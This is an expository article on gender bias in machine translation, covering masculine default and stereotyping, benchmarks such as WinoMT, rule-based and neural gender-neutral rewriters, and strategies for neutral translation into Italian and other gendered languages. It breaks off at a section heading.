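# Gender-neutral language and pronoun neutralisation as a remedy for stereotyping in machine translation

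## How machine translation adds a gender the source does not state

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another, by dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL or by general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT. Languages differ in how much a sentence must indicate about people's gender, so a translation system often has to write "he" or "she" where the original had neither. Systems tend to choose the gender that people associate with the person's occupation, or simply the masculine. One proposed remedy is gender-neutral wording, which uses singular "they" or a phrasing that marks no gender. Developers can neutralise either the system's training text or its output. Two competing remedies are to state a gender explicitly, usually by letting the user pick, and to use newly coined forms for non-binary people, whose gender is neither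 simply male nor simply female.

### Which words force a choice

In their survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sort languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish, Finnish and Basque, do not mark gender in third-person pronouns or noun grammar, and express it only in a few word pairs such as "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages, such as English, mark gender mainly on pronouns and a few nouns like "actress". In grammatical gender languages, such as Italian and German, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives and other words agree with it.

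No word in the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" carries a gender. "O" is the pronoun for any third person, "bir" means "a", and "doktor" means "doctor". English needs a subject pronoun, and only that word can add a gender to the translation. The statistics blog StatsChat (2016) pointed out that "he is a doctor", "she is a doctor" and "they are a doctor" can each be the correct translation.

Translating from English into Italian can require marking gender on several words in a sentence. "The doctor is tired" becomes either "il dottore è stanco" or "la dottoressa è stanca", with the article, noun and adjective all changing. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in English–Italian translation, adds possessives, relative pronouns and some past participles to the list of words that can show gender. First-person sentences can also show gender,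 since "I am happy" is "sono contenta" for a woman and "sono contento" for a man. Some Italian adjectives, such as "sensibile" (sensitive), have one form for both genders. But Italian has no established counterpart to singular "they", so a neutral sentence takes far more rewording in Italian than in English.

### Why the likelier gender wins

Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web, according to *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, which Kuczmarski (2018) wrote for the company. In training, the system receives a source sentence and adjusts its weights to make each word of the human translation more probable. A gender cue in the source (anything that states or implies the person's gender) helps the system predict the pronoun. Without one, the system can do no better than match the proportions of pronouns in its data.

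Suppose, with invented figures, that translators wrote "he" in 70 of every 100 sentences resembling the Turkish "o bir doktor", "she" in 25 and "they" in 5. A well-trained system will give the three pronouns probabilities of about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Systems usually choose their output with beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable candidates at each step and returns the best one at the end. The user therefore sees "he" every time rather than 70 percent of the time. Savoldi and colleagues cite work by Roberts and colleagues showing that beam search skews output toward the more frequent, masculine pronouns, while sampling does not. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so it would restore the 70:25:5 split, but each "he" would still have no basis in the Turkish.

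Gender imbalances in training data partly reflect who was speaking and how people write. Women spoke only 30 percent of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that many systems have trained on. In another corpus, the linguist Romaine found 155 phrases such as "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and 14 instances of "male doctor", which suggests that writers assume a doctor is a man unless they say otherwise.

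### Stereotyping and masculine default

Two different regularities feed into those probabilities. One belongs to the particular word: "nurse" occurs near "she" more often than "engineer" does. The other is general, because masculine forms are more common overall. A simple way to write this for an occupation *w* is

log [ P(he) / P(she) ] = *m* + *s*(*w*)

where *m* is the same for every occupation and *s*(*w*) varies from one to the next. Stereotyping, choosing a gender from an association when the source gives no cue, is the variation in *s*(*w*). Masculine default, choosing masculine forms whatever the occupation, is a large positive *m*. A system that wrote "he" for every nurse and every engineer would have a complete masculine default and show no stereotyping in its output at all.

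Real systems have shown both a masculine default and an association between occupation and gender. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations from United States labour statistics into sentences like "o bir doktor" in Turkish and eleven other languages, and ran them through Google Translate into English in April 2018. The pronoun was masculine in 59 percent of cases, feminine in 12 percent and neutral in 16 percent; they could not extract a pronoun from the rest. "She" appeared for 23 percent of healthcare jobs and 4 percent of jobs in science and engineering, but "he" was more common in both groups. Even in healthcare support, where 87 percent of American workers are women, the system produced "he" in 44 percent of cases and "she" in 25 percent, so the masculine default outweighed the association with women.

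American employment figures are an awkward benchmark for sentences translated from Yoruba or Hungarian. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) addressed this for Hungarian by using employment data from both the source and target countries, along with a Hungarian survey of which jobs people see as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, but far more often against women.

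Masculine default and stereotyping can also favour different genders. In August 2024, for *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) had four systems translate "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. A stereotype about couples would make the partner a woman, but ten of the twelve translations made the partner a man. The reviewers suggest that masculine default had overridden the stereotype.

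A remedy can therefore make a system produce more feminine forms while leaving its stereotyping of occupations in place. Costa-jussà and de Jorge further trained a system on Wikipedia biographies with equal numbers of masculine and feminine references. Savoldi and colleagues report that the system then produced more feminine forms overall, but improved less on sentences in which a person's occupation went against gender stereotypes. Counting how often "she" appears is a poor test of success, since the increase may come entirely from occupations stereotyped as female, such as hairdressing.

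### Tests with a right answer and tests without one

The best-known test is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, assembled from two existing English test sets. It has 3,888 sentences. Each mentions two people by their roles and contains one pronoun that refers to one of them, for example:

> The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the ...

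Here "she" refers to the developer, so an Italian translation should make the developer feminine. The pronoun is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240, and stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles are equally common. The system translates every sentence into a language with grammatical gender, an alignment program finds the words that correspond to "the developer", and a grammatical analyser identifies their gender. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the automatic result 87 percent of the time, close to the 90 percent rate at which they agreed with one another.

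Three scores come out. Accuracy is the share of key people with the right gender. The other two are differences in F1, a measure that combines how many of the required forms a system produced with how many of the forms it produced were right:

ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔS = F1(stereotypical roles) − F1(non-stereotypical roles)

A high ΔG points toward a masculine default and a high ΔS toward stereotyping. In the 2019 results, Microsoft Translator had a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2 when translating into German, so it handled men and women equally well overall but did much worse when their jobs went against stereotype. SYSTRAN, another commercial system, showed the opposite pattern into Arabic, with a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of 5.3. Google Translate got the gender right in 53 percent of the Spanish translations. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the women's job titles and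 "handsome" before the men's, the figure rose to 63 percent, even though the pronoun already indicated the person's gender.

WinoMT sentences contain a gender cue, so a system that ignores it has made a mistake. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) gives an example in which "the housekeeper" was translated as the feminine "la governante", although the sentence refers to the housekeeper as "he". The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" has no gender cue, so neither "he" nor "she" is an error. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) observes that one such translation may be harmless but a pattern across many is not. To call the pattern biased, a researcher has to compare it with a standard, such as an even split, the labour market or public perception, and the conclusion depends partly on which standard they choose.

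A neutral translation is accurate when the source leaves gender open, but it loses information when the source says "she". A high WinoMT score is evidence that a system uses gender cues in the source, but it is little evidence of how the system translates sentences without them.

The test has gaps even within what it is meant to measure. Nothing in the sample sentence reveals the designer's gender, and the scoring leaves the designer out. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, examined a system given extra training on simple sentences balanced between men and women. Its accuracy into German rose from 60 to 82 percent. But the share of cases in which the second person received the same gender as the first also rose, by 27 percentage points, so the system had partly learned to apply one gender to everyone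 in the sentence. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) points out that a correct form does not show whether the system used the context or had assumed that gender from the start.

### The harms

Savoldi and colleagues divide the harms into representational ones, which concern how a text portrays people, and allocational ones, which concern who gets what. Representational harms can affect the person described, as when a translation presents a woman who is a doctor as a man, or when a system that produces only "he" and "she" leaves out non-binary people. Stereotyping also harms women as a group by tying them to less prestigious jobs, and fluent output makes it hard for a reader to notice that the gender was a guess. Saunders and colleagues note that users may also not want a translation of their own words to make them appear to endorse a stereotype.

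The allocational harm is that women get a worse service. A woman who machine-translates her own biography has to find and correct the masculine forms, which a man mostly does not have to do. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What the Harm?* and found that correcting machine output into feminine forms takes more time and effort, and so costs more, than correcting it into masculine forms. This harm is the best documented. Representational harms are intrinsically difficult to estimate, according to the 2021 survey, and the benchmarks give only a rough idea of their extent.

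### Where one can intervene

The problem is older than current systems. Frank and colleagues described gender errors in English–German translation in 2004, and in 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger reported that a commercial system had repeatedly called her "he" in a translated interview. She raised this with Google and other language-processing experts, who listened for about twenty minutes and answered, "We can fix that!" Prates and colleagues published their study of Google Translate in 2018, and in December of that year Google began to offer both feminine and masculine translations for some queries. Savoldi and colleagues began their 2025 review of 133 papers with Schiebinger's anecdote and concluded that no single technical fix exists. In February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both still translated the same neutral Finnish pronoun as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a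 nurse.

Of those 133 papers, 51 propose a remedy. Remedies can act at four points, the earliest being the training data. Developers can balance the data, replace gendered words with neutral ones, or use counterfactual swapping, which adds copies of sentences with the masculine and feminine words exchanged.

Gender can also be controlled during translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues put a tag for the speaker's gender in front of each source sentence. Moryossef and colleagues got a similar effect without changing the system, by adding a phrase such as "she said to them" before the sentence and deleting its translation afterwards. With a general-purpose language model, a user can ask for masculine, feminine or neutral forms in the prompt. Tags and added phrases require someone to know the gender already, but a request for neutral forms does not.

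After translation, a second program can rewrite the output from masculine to feminine, or from gendered to neutral. This requires no change to the translation system but adds another component to maintain.

The last place is the interface, which Google changed in 2018 so that a user who typed "o bir doktor" saw both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" and could choose between them. Kuczmarski wrote at the time that Google was also thinking about non-binary gender but had left it out of the launch.

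## The case for neutral wording, and how English pronouns are rewritten

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not specify the doctor's gender. Translating it as "He is a doctor" adds the information that the doctor is a man. "They are a doctor", where "they" refers to one person of unknown gender, leaves the gender open as the original does. The general argument for neutral wording is that a translation should not specify what the source leaves open, and a neutral form adds the least information.

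*Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for neutral wording in translation from English into Italian. Neutral wording avoids the misgendering, exclusion and stereotyping that come from unsupported guesses about gender, and it includes non-binary people without the system having to know who they are. It also uses words that are already standard, which matters in official documents, where neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "xe") are not widely accepted.

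With neutral wording, a system also doesn't need to infer someone's pronouns when nobody has supplied them. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) call such inference an "anti-goal" in *They, Them, Theirs*. They wanted people to be able to choose their own pronouns, and they built a neutral rewriter, a program that turns a gendered English sentence into a neutral one.

A translation should not always assert as little as possible, though, because a neutral translation of "she" loses information. The argument supports neutral wording only where the source does not specify gender. Even there, readers can mistake "they" for a plural. Piergentili and colleagues also accept that a system has to apply neutral wording with care, or people will find it intrusive and feel that their language is being policed.

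### When to neutralise and when to keep gender

To work out when a system should neutralise, Piergentili and colleagues compared 30 guidelines on inclusive writing from universities, governments and international bodies, half of them in English and half in Italian. The English guidelines mostly allow for people who are neither men nor women, while the Italian ones mostly do not. The Italian guidelines often recommend naming both genders, as in "i professori e le professoresse" (the male professors and the female professors). The researchers set that advice aside because it states gender instead of avoiding it. They then proposed three conditions for a translation system.

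The basic condition is that the translation should not express gender when the system cannot properly establish it from the source. For example, the stereotyped Italian translation of "We train nurses to do it" uses "le infermiere" (female nurses), while the neutral one uses "il personale infermieristico" (nursing staff).

Conversely, if the source has a gender cue, the translation should express that gender. Cues include pronouns, titles such as "Mr", and nouns such as "wife". In "Even the lead singer herself abandoned the project", the word "herself" shows that the singer is female, so the Italian should be feminine. Names do not count because they are an unreliable guide to gender and vary between cultures. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Information from outside the text does count, such as a note identifying the speaker.

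The remaining condition is that a system should not carry masculine generics, which are masculine words for people in general, into the translation. In "Earth was pristine before men appeared", "men" means human beings, so the Italian should refer to human beings. But in a sentence about a disease that affects "more commonly men", the word means males, and neutralising it would change the meaning. When the intended sense is unclear, Piergentili and colleagues consider neutral wording safest.

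The proposal makes one exception, for people talking about themselves. If a speaker says "when I was a freshman in college", it would keep the Italian masculine, on the assumption that speakers choose the words that suit them. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because American women routinely call themselves freshmen and the rule would give them masculine forms in Italian.

Piergentili and colleagues call neutrality under these conditions a "dynamic constraint", one that the system must apply to some people and not to others. The cue to a person's gender may also be in a different sentence. One of their examples mentions "a young man" and only in the next sentence refers to him as a professor. A system that translates each sentence separately would neutralise "professor", although the text has already given the person's gender. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Negri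 and colleagues (2025) found that language models translating from English into four European languages could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate but did not consistently produce it.

Neutral wording is much easier to produce in English. The guidelines suggest several ways to avoid a gendered pronoun, such as making the subject plural ("all judges must certify that they...") or dropping the pronoun ("before applying" for "before he may apply"). Singular "they" is simpler because it leaves the sentence structure almost intact, and both of the main English rewriters rely on it.

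### Why find-and-replace fails

A program that only replaced "he" and "she" with "they" would get many sentences wrong. English pronouns change form according to their role, and the feminine and masculine sets each use one form for two roles:

| Role | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | she | he | they |
| Object | her | him | them |
| Before a noun | her | his | their |
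| Standing alone | hers | his | theirs |
| Reflexive | herself | himself | themselves |

The program has to work out the grammatical role of "her" before replacing it, because "her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her". Similarly, "his" can become "their" or "theirs", and "he's" becomes "they're" when it means "he is" and "they've" when it means "he has".

The other difficulty is that the program has to find the subject of every verb to make the verb agree with it. In Sun and colleagues' example, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" must become "grow" because its subject changes from "he" to "they", but "is" stays the same because its subject is "dream".

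### A rewriter trained on its own rules

A neural network could learn all this from examples, but hardly any text exists in matching gendered and neutral versions. Sun and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Google, created their own. They started with 100 million Wikipedia sentences and kept the 15 million that contained feminine or masculine pronouns but not both, since a mixture suggests two people. The filter is rough, because a sentence such as "she thanked her" passes even though it is about two women.

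They then wrote an algorithm to neutralise each sentence. Regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, replaced every "he" and "she" with "they" and replaced nouns on a short list, so that "fireman" became "firefighter". A dependency parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, then identified the verbs whose subject had been "he" or "she", and a set of rules made those verbs plural.

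For ambiguous pronouns the algorithm used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It generated each possible version, such as "This is their pen" and "This is them pen", and had GPT-2 calculate the perplexity of each. For a sentence of *n* words, perplexity is

exp [ −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(word *i* | the words before it) ]

A low value means that the model finds the sentence predictable. "Them pen" is very improbable English, so the algorithm keeps "their pen".

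Sun and colleagues used the algorithm to generate millions of sentence pairs without human labelling. They then trained a Transformer, the standard neural network design for translation, on these pairs to turn gendered English into neutral English in one step instead of the algorithm's several. They added sentences without gendered words, paired with identical copies, so that the model would learn to leave such text unchanged. They also added versions with the gender swapped, so that the "he" and "she" forms of a sentence led to the same neutral result.

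### Scoring a rewrite

To compare the two, Sun and colleagues had people write neutral versions of 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, films and jokes, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. Their main measure was word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct sentence

One of their examples is "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark". The correct neutral version is "They sing in the shower and dance in the dark". Three of the ten words change ("she", "sings" and "dances"), so a program that left the sentence untouched would get 30 percent of the words wrong.

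The algorithm changed "she" and "sings" but not "dances", one error in ten words, for an error rate of 10 percent. The parser had mislabelled the part of speech of "dances", an easy mistake because the word can also be a plural noun. The neural model rewrote the whole sentence correctly.

Over the full test set, about one word in eight (12.40 percent) needed correcting in the unchanged sentences. The algorithm reduced this to 0.63 percent and the model to 0.99 percent. The model was slightly worse overall, but nearly half of its mistakes involved rare items such as emojis, symbols and spacing. Pronouns and verbs accounted for nearly three-quarters of the algorithm's mistakes and less than half of the model's, so the two probably handled the grammar of neutralising about equally well.

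### Why NeuTral's neural model beat its rules

*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) followed the same plan with different tools. A tagger and parser determined whether "her" should become "them" or "their", and LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, corrected the verbs. An optional word list, which drew on European Parliament guidelines, replaced nouns such as "chairman". The list treats "freshman" as generic and changes it to "first-year student", whereas Piergentili and colleagues would respect the word as a speaker's statement of gender.

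Vanmassenhove and colleagues applied these rules to about 2.26 million Reddit sentences, chosen so that all the gendered pronoun forms were well represented, and trained a Transformer on the output. They tested both the rules and the Transformer on three sets of sentences: WinoBias+, which contains artificial sentences about people in various occupations, and two sets of real sentences, one from film and television subtitles and one from Reddit. The table gives word error rates for both projects.

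| Test set | Sentences | Unchanged text | Rules | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 500 | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| WinoBias+ | 3,167 | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| OpenSubtitles | 500 | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Reddit | 500 | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

The NeuTral model was trained only on the output of the rules, yet it made fewer mistakes than the rules did. Vanmassenhove and colleagues classified every error by hand. Across the three sets, the rules produced 36 verb agreement errors, usually where other words separated the verb from its pronoun, while the neural model produced 5. Tagger mistakes caused another 17 errors in the rules' output, such as "They saw their run fast" for "He saw her run fast", and the neural model made no errors of that kind.

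Such errors are a scattered minority in the training data. A model that outputs the most probable word will always write the majority form, which is correct here. Translation systems default to "he" for the same reason. If the rules produced the same mistake every time, the model would reproduce it, because it would have no correct examples to learn from.

Sun and colleagues' model should have benefited in the same way, but it did slightly worse than its algorithm. Sun and colleagues point to a mismatch between their clean Wikipedia training text and a test set full of tweets and Reddit posts. Vanmassenhove and colleagues instead credit the better quality of their own rules. The mismatch may matter more, since the two sets of rules had similar error rates on informal text (0.63 and 0.52 percent) and the NeuTral model made fewer errors on Reddit, the source of its training data, than on subtitles.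 But the NeuTral model also beat its rules on subtitles and on WinoBias+, neither of which it had trained on, so familiarity with the text cannot fully explain the result.

The near-zero error rates have stayed below 1 percent in later work, but the ranking of the two projects has not held up. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, found that the reference answers for NeuTral's test sets also corrected grammar mistakes unrelated to gender. They removed those corrections, fixed some annotation errors and rescored the NeuTral model's output. Its word error rate rose from 0.02 to 0.75 percent on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.43 percent on subtitles. They attribute the increase to grammar corrections that the model makes but the new references lack. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *GATE X-E*, tried to run the NeuTral model and could not reproduce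 its published results.

Amrhein and colleagues also produced training data in reverse, by collecting web text that already contained neutral forms and using rules to make it gendered. Any mistakes the rules make then end up in the input, while the model learns to produce sentences that people wrote. In English this worked about as well as the original direction, with error rates between 0.04 and 0.43 percent on the sets that needed rewriting. The reverse method is mainly useful for languages that are much harder to neutralise by rule.

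### What the error rates leave out

All of these figures measure whether a program rewrites sentences correctly, so they provide no evidence about stereotyping. In the tests, the rewriter receives a finished English sentence, and the right answer is the same whether the original pronoun was "he" or "she". A translation system could keep associating nurses with women and engineers with men, and the word error rate of a rewriter placed after it would not change. The rewriter would hide the guessed pronoun from the reader without altering the associations that produced it.

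Word error rate does not track neutrality very closely. "They sings in the shower and dances in the dark" is ungrammatical but gender-neutral, and it has an error rate of 20 percent. "She sing in the shower and dance in the dark" keeps the gendered pronoun but has an error rate of only 10 percent.

When errors are counted word by word, a missing space can count as much as a complete failure to rewrite the pronouns. One headline in the test set of Sun and colleagues ends "could cost him his job". Their model wrote "cost them theirjob", which counts as two errors in a 14-word headline, one substitution and one deletion. Leaving "him" and "his" unchanged would also have counted as two errors.

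Counting errors per word also makes mistakes look rarer than a reader would find them, because most words never needed to change. Rarrick and colleagues at Microsoft therefore prefer to count sentences that match the correct version exactly. They ran the algorithm of Sun and colleagues on English sentences, translated from Turkish, in which only the pronouns showed gender. Its word error rate was 0.53 percent, but about 4 percent of the sentences contained a mistake.

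### Whose pronouns change

Sun and colleagues restrict their rewriter to sentences about a single person and warn against using it on general text. When a sentence mentions two people, neutralising every pronoun can make it hard to follow. For example, "She gave him her umbrella" becomes "They gave them their umbrella".

NeuTral Rewriter accepts sentences about several people but cannot neutralise the pronouns of only one of them. If a sentence mentions a woman who uses "she" and a colleague whose gender is unknown, the program changes the pronouns of both. Vanmassenhove and colleagues wanted to add a way to choose whose pronouns are changed in later work, so that its output could match individual preferences. That requires coreference resolution, working out which pronouns refer to the same person, which is harder than finding the subject of a verb.

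Sun and colleagues also report that both their algorithm and their model made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones. GPT-2 sometimes chose wrongly between "their" and "them" when replacing "her", a choice that never arises with "him". The model was also at a disadvantage because about 70 percent of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine. The swapped copies were meant to compensate, but the researchers thought adding naturally written feminine sentences would help.

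### Attaching a rewriter to a translation system

The simplest approach is to run the rewriter on the finished translation. The system translates "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor", the rewriter changes this to "they are a doctor", and the interface shows the neutral version alone or beside the gendered ones. Sun and colleagues suggested showing them side by side when a sentence has no gender cue. Vanmassenhove and colleagues pointed out that this would also help with Spanish, which often omits the subject pronoun. "Trabaja en una empresa" means that someone works in a company, but in May 2021 Google Translate, Bing and DeepL all gave only the version with "he". A rewriter can also neutralise text before a system trains on it, but the evidence for that use is separate.

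Neither of these rewriters uses the source sentence, so neither can detect whether a "she" was a guess. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, identified three conditions under which a program can safely ignore the source. The source language must have no gendered pronouns, neither the source sentence nor its translation may contain a gendered noun such as "sister", and no information from outside the sentence may bear on the person's gender. The translation system must then have added any "he" or "she" in the English, so the program can neutralise all of them.

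This logic fails when the source contains a gendered noun. "Kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu" says that someone asked their sibling about visiting. Adding "kız" before "kardeşine" makes the sibling a sister. A system may translate both sentences as "He asked his sister if she would visit." A neutral version of the first should replace every gendered word, giving "They asked their sibling if they would visit." A neutral version of the second should keep "sister" and "she" and change only "he" and "his". A program that has only the English cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot meet the condition that a translation should keep the gender the source expresses.

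Generating the neutral version directly from the source would avoid this problem, but it can also change wording unrelated to gender. Rarrick and colleagues recount that Google's 2018 system used a tag in front of the source sentence to specify a masculine or feminine translation. The two translations often differed in more than gender, and Google later switched to rewriting a single translation. Rewriting keeps the alternatives identical apart from the gendered words, which makes them easy to compare.

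A neutral rewrite can help produce the gendered alternatives. Each neutral pronoun form has only one role, so if "his" was rewritten as "theirs", it stood alone and its feminine counterpart is "hers". Using this method, Rarrick and colleagues got at least 98 percent of the masculine and feminine versions exactly right.

### Have language models taken over?

In research, language models have largely replaced the older rules, although the rules remain competitive on simple sentences. Rarrick and colleagues compared the two on English translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian in which only pronouns showed gender. Given a one-line instruction and five examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 97 to 99 percent of the sentences exactly right, depending on the language, against 94 to 96 percent for the algorithm of Sun and colleagues. However, the algorithm had a lower word error rate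 in three of the four languages. The language model sometimes changed words it should have left alone, turning "your House" into "their House", and sometimes returned only the word "none".

A language model can also use the source sentence, which the 2021 rewriters could not. Rarrick and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source sentence and its English translation. They instructed it to list the people in the translation, find the words for them in the source, check whether those words showed gender, and then change the wording only for people whose gender the source left open. These steps in effect apply the first two conditions of Piergentili and colleagues.

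GPT-4 matched the correct neutral version in 98 or 99 percent of cases when only pronouns needed changing and everyone in the translation had the same gender. With gendered nouns, the figure fell to between 53 and 76 percent. Some of those mismatches were acceptable alternatives, such as "Chairperson" where the reference had "Honored President". But a Turkish annotator who examined the failures found that the most common problem was a gendered noun that the model should have changed but didn't.

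GPT-4 also neutralised pronouns it should have kept. When the source gave everyone's gender, it correctly left the sentence unchanged in 80 to 88 percent of cases for Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, and in 53 percent for Persian. A typical mistake was "the man has something under their coat". This does little harm because "man" still conveys the gender, and counting such sentences as correct raises the rates to between 91 and 95 percent. Both models are several generations old, so current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

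The same shift has happened in other languages. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) found that general open-weight language models outperformed the only dedicated Italian rewriter. For Spanish, *Implementing Gender-Inclusivity in MT Output using Automatic Post-Editing with LLMs* (Nunziatini and Diego) used language models to revise a translation system's output. GPT-4 neutralised the output successfully but often made unnecessary changes, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had in English.

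Evaluation has changed too. In a 2026 competition on gender-inclusive rewriting, the organisers used a language model to rate how well each system removed assumptions about gender, used neutral wording, and preserved meaning and fluency. Human experts checked some of the ratings. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, entered a language model fine-tuned on the English sentence pairs provided. It scored 80 percent on each criterion and came third of nine. This score is not directly comparable with a 2021 rewriter's word error rate of below 1 percent, because the ratings cover the quality of the whole rewrite, while word error rate counts differences from one reference sentence, and most words already match that reference before any rewriting.

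## Neutral translation into languages that mark gender on many words

An English rewriter mostly changes pronouns and verbs, which would achieve little in grammatical gender languages such as Italian, German, Spanish and Greek. Take the sentence "The new teachers have to hand in the documents", which has no gendered words. The usual Italian translation has four, shown in bold:

> **I nuovi professori** sono **tenuti** a consegnare i documenti.

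If the teachers were all women, those words would become "le", "nuove", "professoresse" and "tenute". The second "i" would not change, because it belongs to "documenti", and a document's grammatical gender has nothing to do with a person. The sentence has no pronoun to replace, and standard Italian has no neutral alternative to the masculine and feminine endings.

In Italian, replacing only the noun doesn't make a sentence gender-neutral. "Insegnante" ("teacher") has the same singular form for men and women, but in "i nuovi insegnanti sono tenuti" ("the new teachers are required") the article, adjective and participle are still masculine. Piergentili (2026), in *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, found that Italian institutions' guidelines concentrate on nouns and overlook the adjectives, pronouns and verbs that agree with them.

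The words that need changing also differ between languages. For the multilingual test set in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi and colleagues had professional translators write neutral versions of European Parliament sentences. One sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of":

| Language | Gendered | Neutral | Literal meaning of the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | I pensionati | Le persone pensionate | The pensioned people |
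| Spanish | Los pensionistas | Hay pensionistas que | There are pensioners who |
| German | Die Rentner | Die Menschen in Rente | The people in retirement |
| Greek | Οι συνταξιούχοι | Τα συνταξιοδοτημένα άτομα | The retired individuals |

The German plural article "die" is the same for men and women, so only the noun has to change. In Spanish the noun has one form for both, and only the article "los" is masculine. The Spanish translator avoided "los" by writing that there are pensioners who are in favour, which is a weaker claim than the English sentence makes. In sentences that leave gender open, the annotators marked an average of 2.9 gendered words in Italian, 2.6 in Spanish, 2.3 in Greek and 1.8 in German.

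### Four ways to neutralise one sentence

The sentence about the new teachers can lose its gender marking in at least four ways:

| Strategy | Italian | Literal meaning | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (masculine) | I nuovi professori sono tenuti a consegnare i documenti | The new teachers have to hand in the documents | 9 |
| Collective noun | Il nuovo personale docente è tenuto a consegnare i documenti | The new teaching staff has to hand in the documents | 10 |
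| Gender-invariant noun | Ogni insegnante di recente nomina deve consegnare i documenti | Every recently appointed teacher must hand in the documents | 9 |
| Relative clause | Chi insegna da poco deve consegnare i documenti | Whoever has not been teaching long must hand in the documents | 8 |
| Passive | I documenti vanno consegnati | The documents must be handed in | 4 |

Using a collective noun is the smallest change. "Nuovo" and "tenuto" are still masculine, but they now agree with "personale" (staff), which is masculine whatever the gender of the people it refers to. However, the duty then seems to fall on the staff as a body, and the strategy does not work for a single teacher.

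The gender-invariant noun still refers to individual teachers, but using it requires three other changes. "Ogni" (every) replaces the article, "di recente nomina" (recently appointed) replaces "nuovi", and "deve" (must) replaces "sono tenuti". The result isn't longer than the original, but it sounds like an official notice.

The relative clause is short and natural, but it changes the meaning slightly, because a teacher who has just joined the school is new even if they have taught for twenty years. The passive is the shortest version because it leaves out the teachers, so it works only if the reader already knows who has to hand in the documents.

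Some words are hard to neutralise with any of these strategies. Italian has no gender-invariant word for someone's child ("figlio" or "figlia"), and Piergentili notes that avoiding the pair would take a phrase like "person who was conceived or adopted". "I have never been there" is also difficult, because the participle in "non sono mai stato lì" agrees with the speaker's gender. A translator can avoid this with the idiom "non ho mai messo piede lì" (I have never set foot there), but a system would have to depart that far from the source to do the same.

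Even professional translators sometimes lose meaning. One sentence in the test set refers to "the European citizens", and its neutral Italian version has "le popolazioni residenti sul suolo europeo" (the populations living on European soil), which includes the many residents who are not citizens. The Spanish translator had an easier solution, "la ciudadanía europea" (the European citizenry).

Neutral translations are slightly longer on average. In the Italian test set, the neutral versions of sentences that leave gender open average 27.0 words and the gendered versions 24.7, a difference of 9 percent.

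### Who accepts neutral phrasing

In an April 2023 survey, Piergentili asked 98 people who knew Italian and English well to compare masculine and neutral Italian translations of seven sentences from European Union documents. Respondents preferred the neutral translation in 42.5 percent of cases and the masculine one in 21 percent, and found the two equivalent in the rest. Simple neutral substitutions were the most popular. When "gli esseri umani" (human beings) replaced "l'uomo" (man), half preferred the neutral version and about 10 percent the masculine one. Longer rewordings divided respondents more, although most would accept extra length or a change of style in formal writing.

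The respondents were probably more sympathetic to inclusive language than Italians in general, because they were volunteers, most had a master's degree, and women outnumbered men 57 to 33. A linguist who specialises in inclusive language wrote the neutral versions. The survey is therefore good evidence that well-written neutral Italian is acceptable in official prose, but weak evidence about machine output or casual conversation.

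Institutions such as the European Parliament and the United Nations recommend neutral phrasing in official prose. Governments disagree about inclusive language more broadly. Piergentili collected news headlines from several countries, some about legislation to promote inclusive forms and others about bans on them. Neomorphemes, new word endings that some writers use in place of masculine and feminine ones, are more contentious than neutral phrasing.

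### A German rewriter built from biased translations

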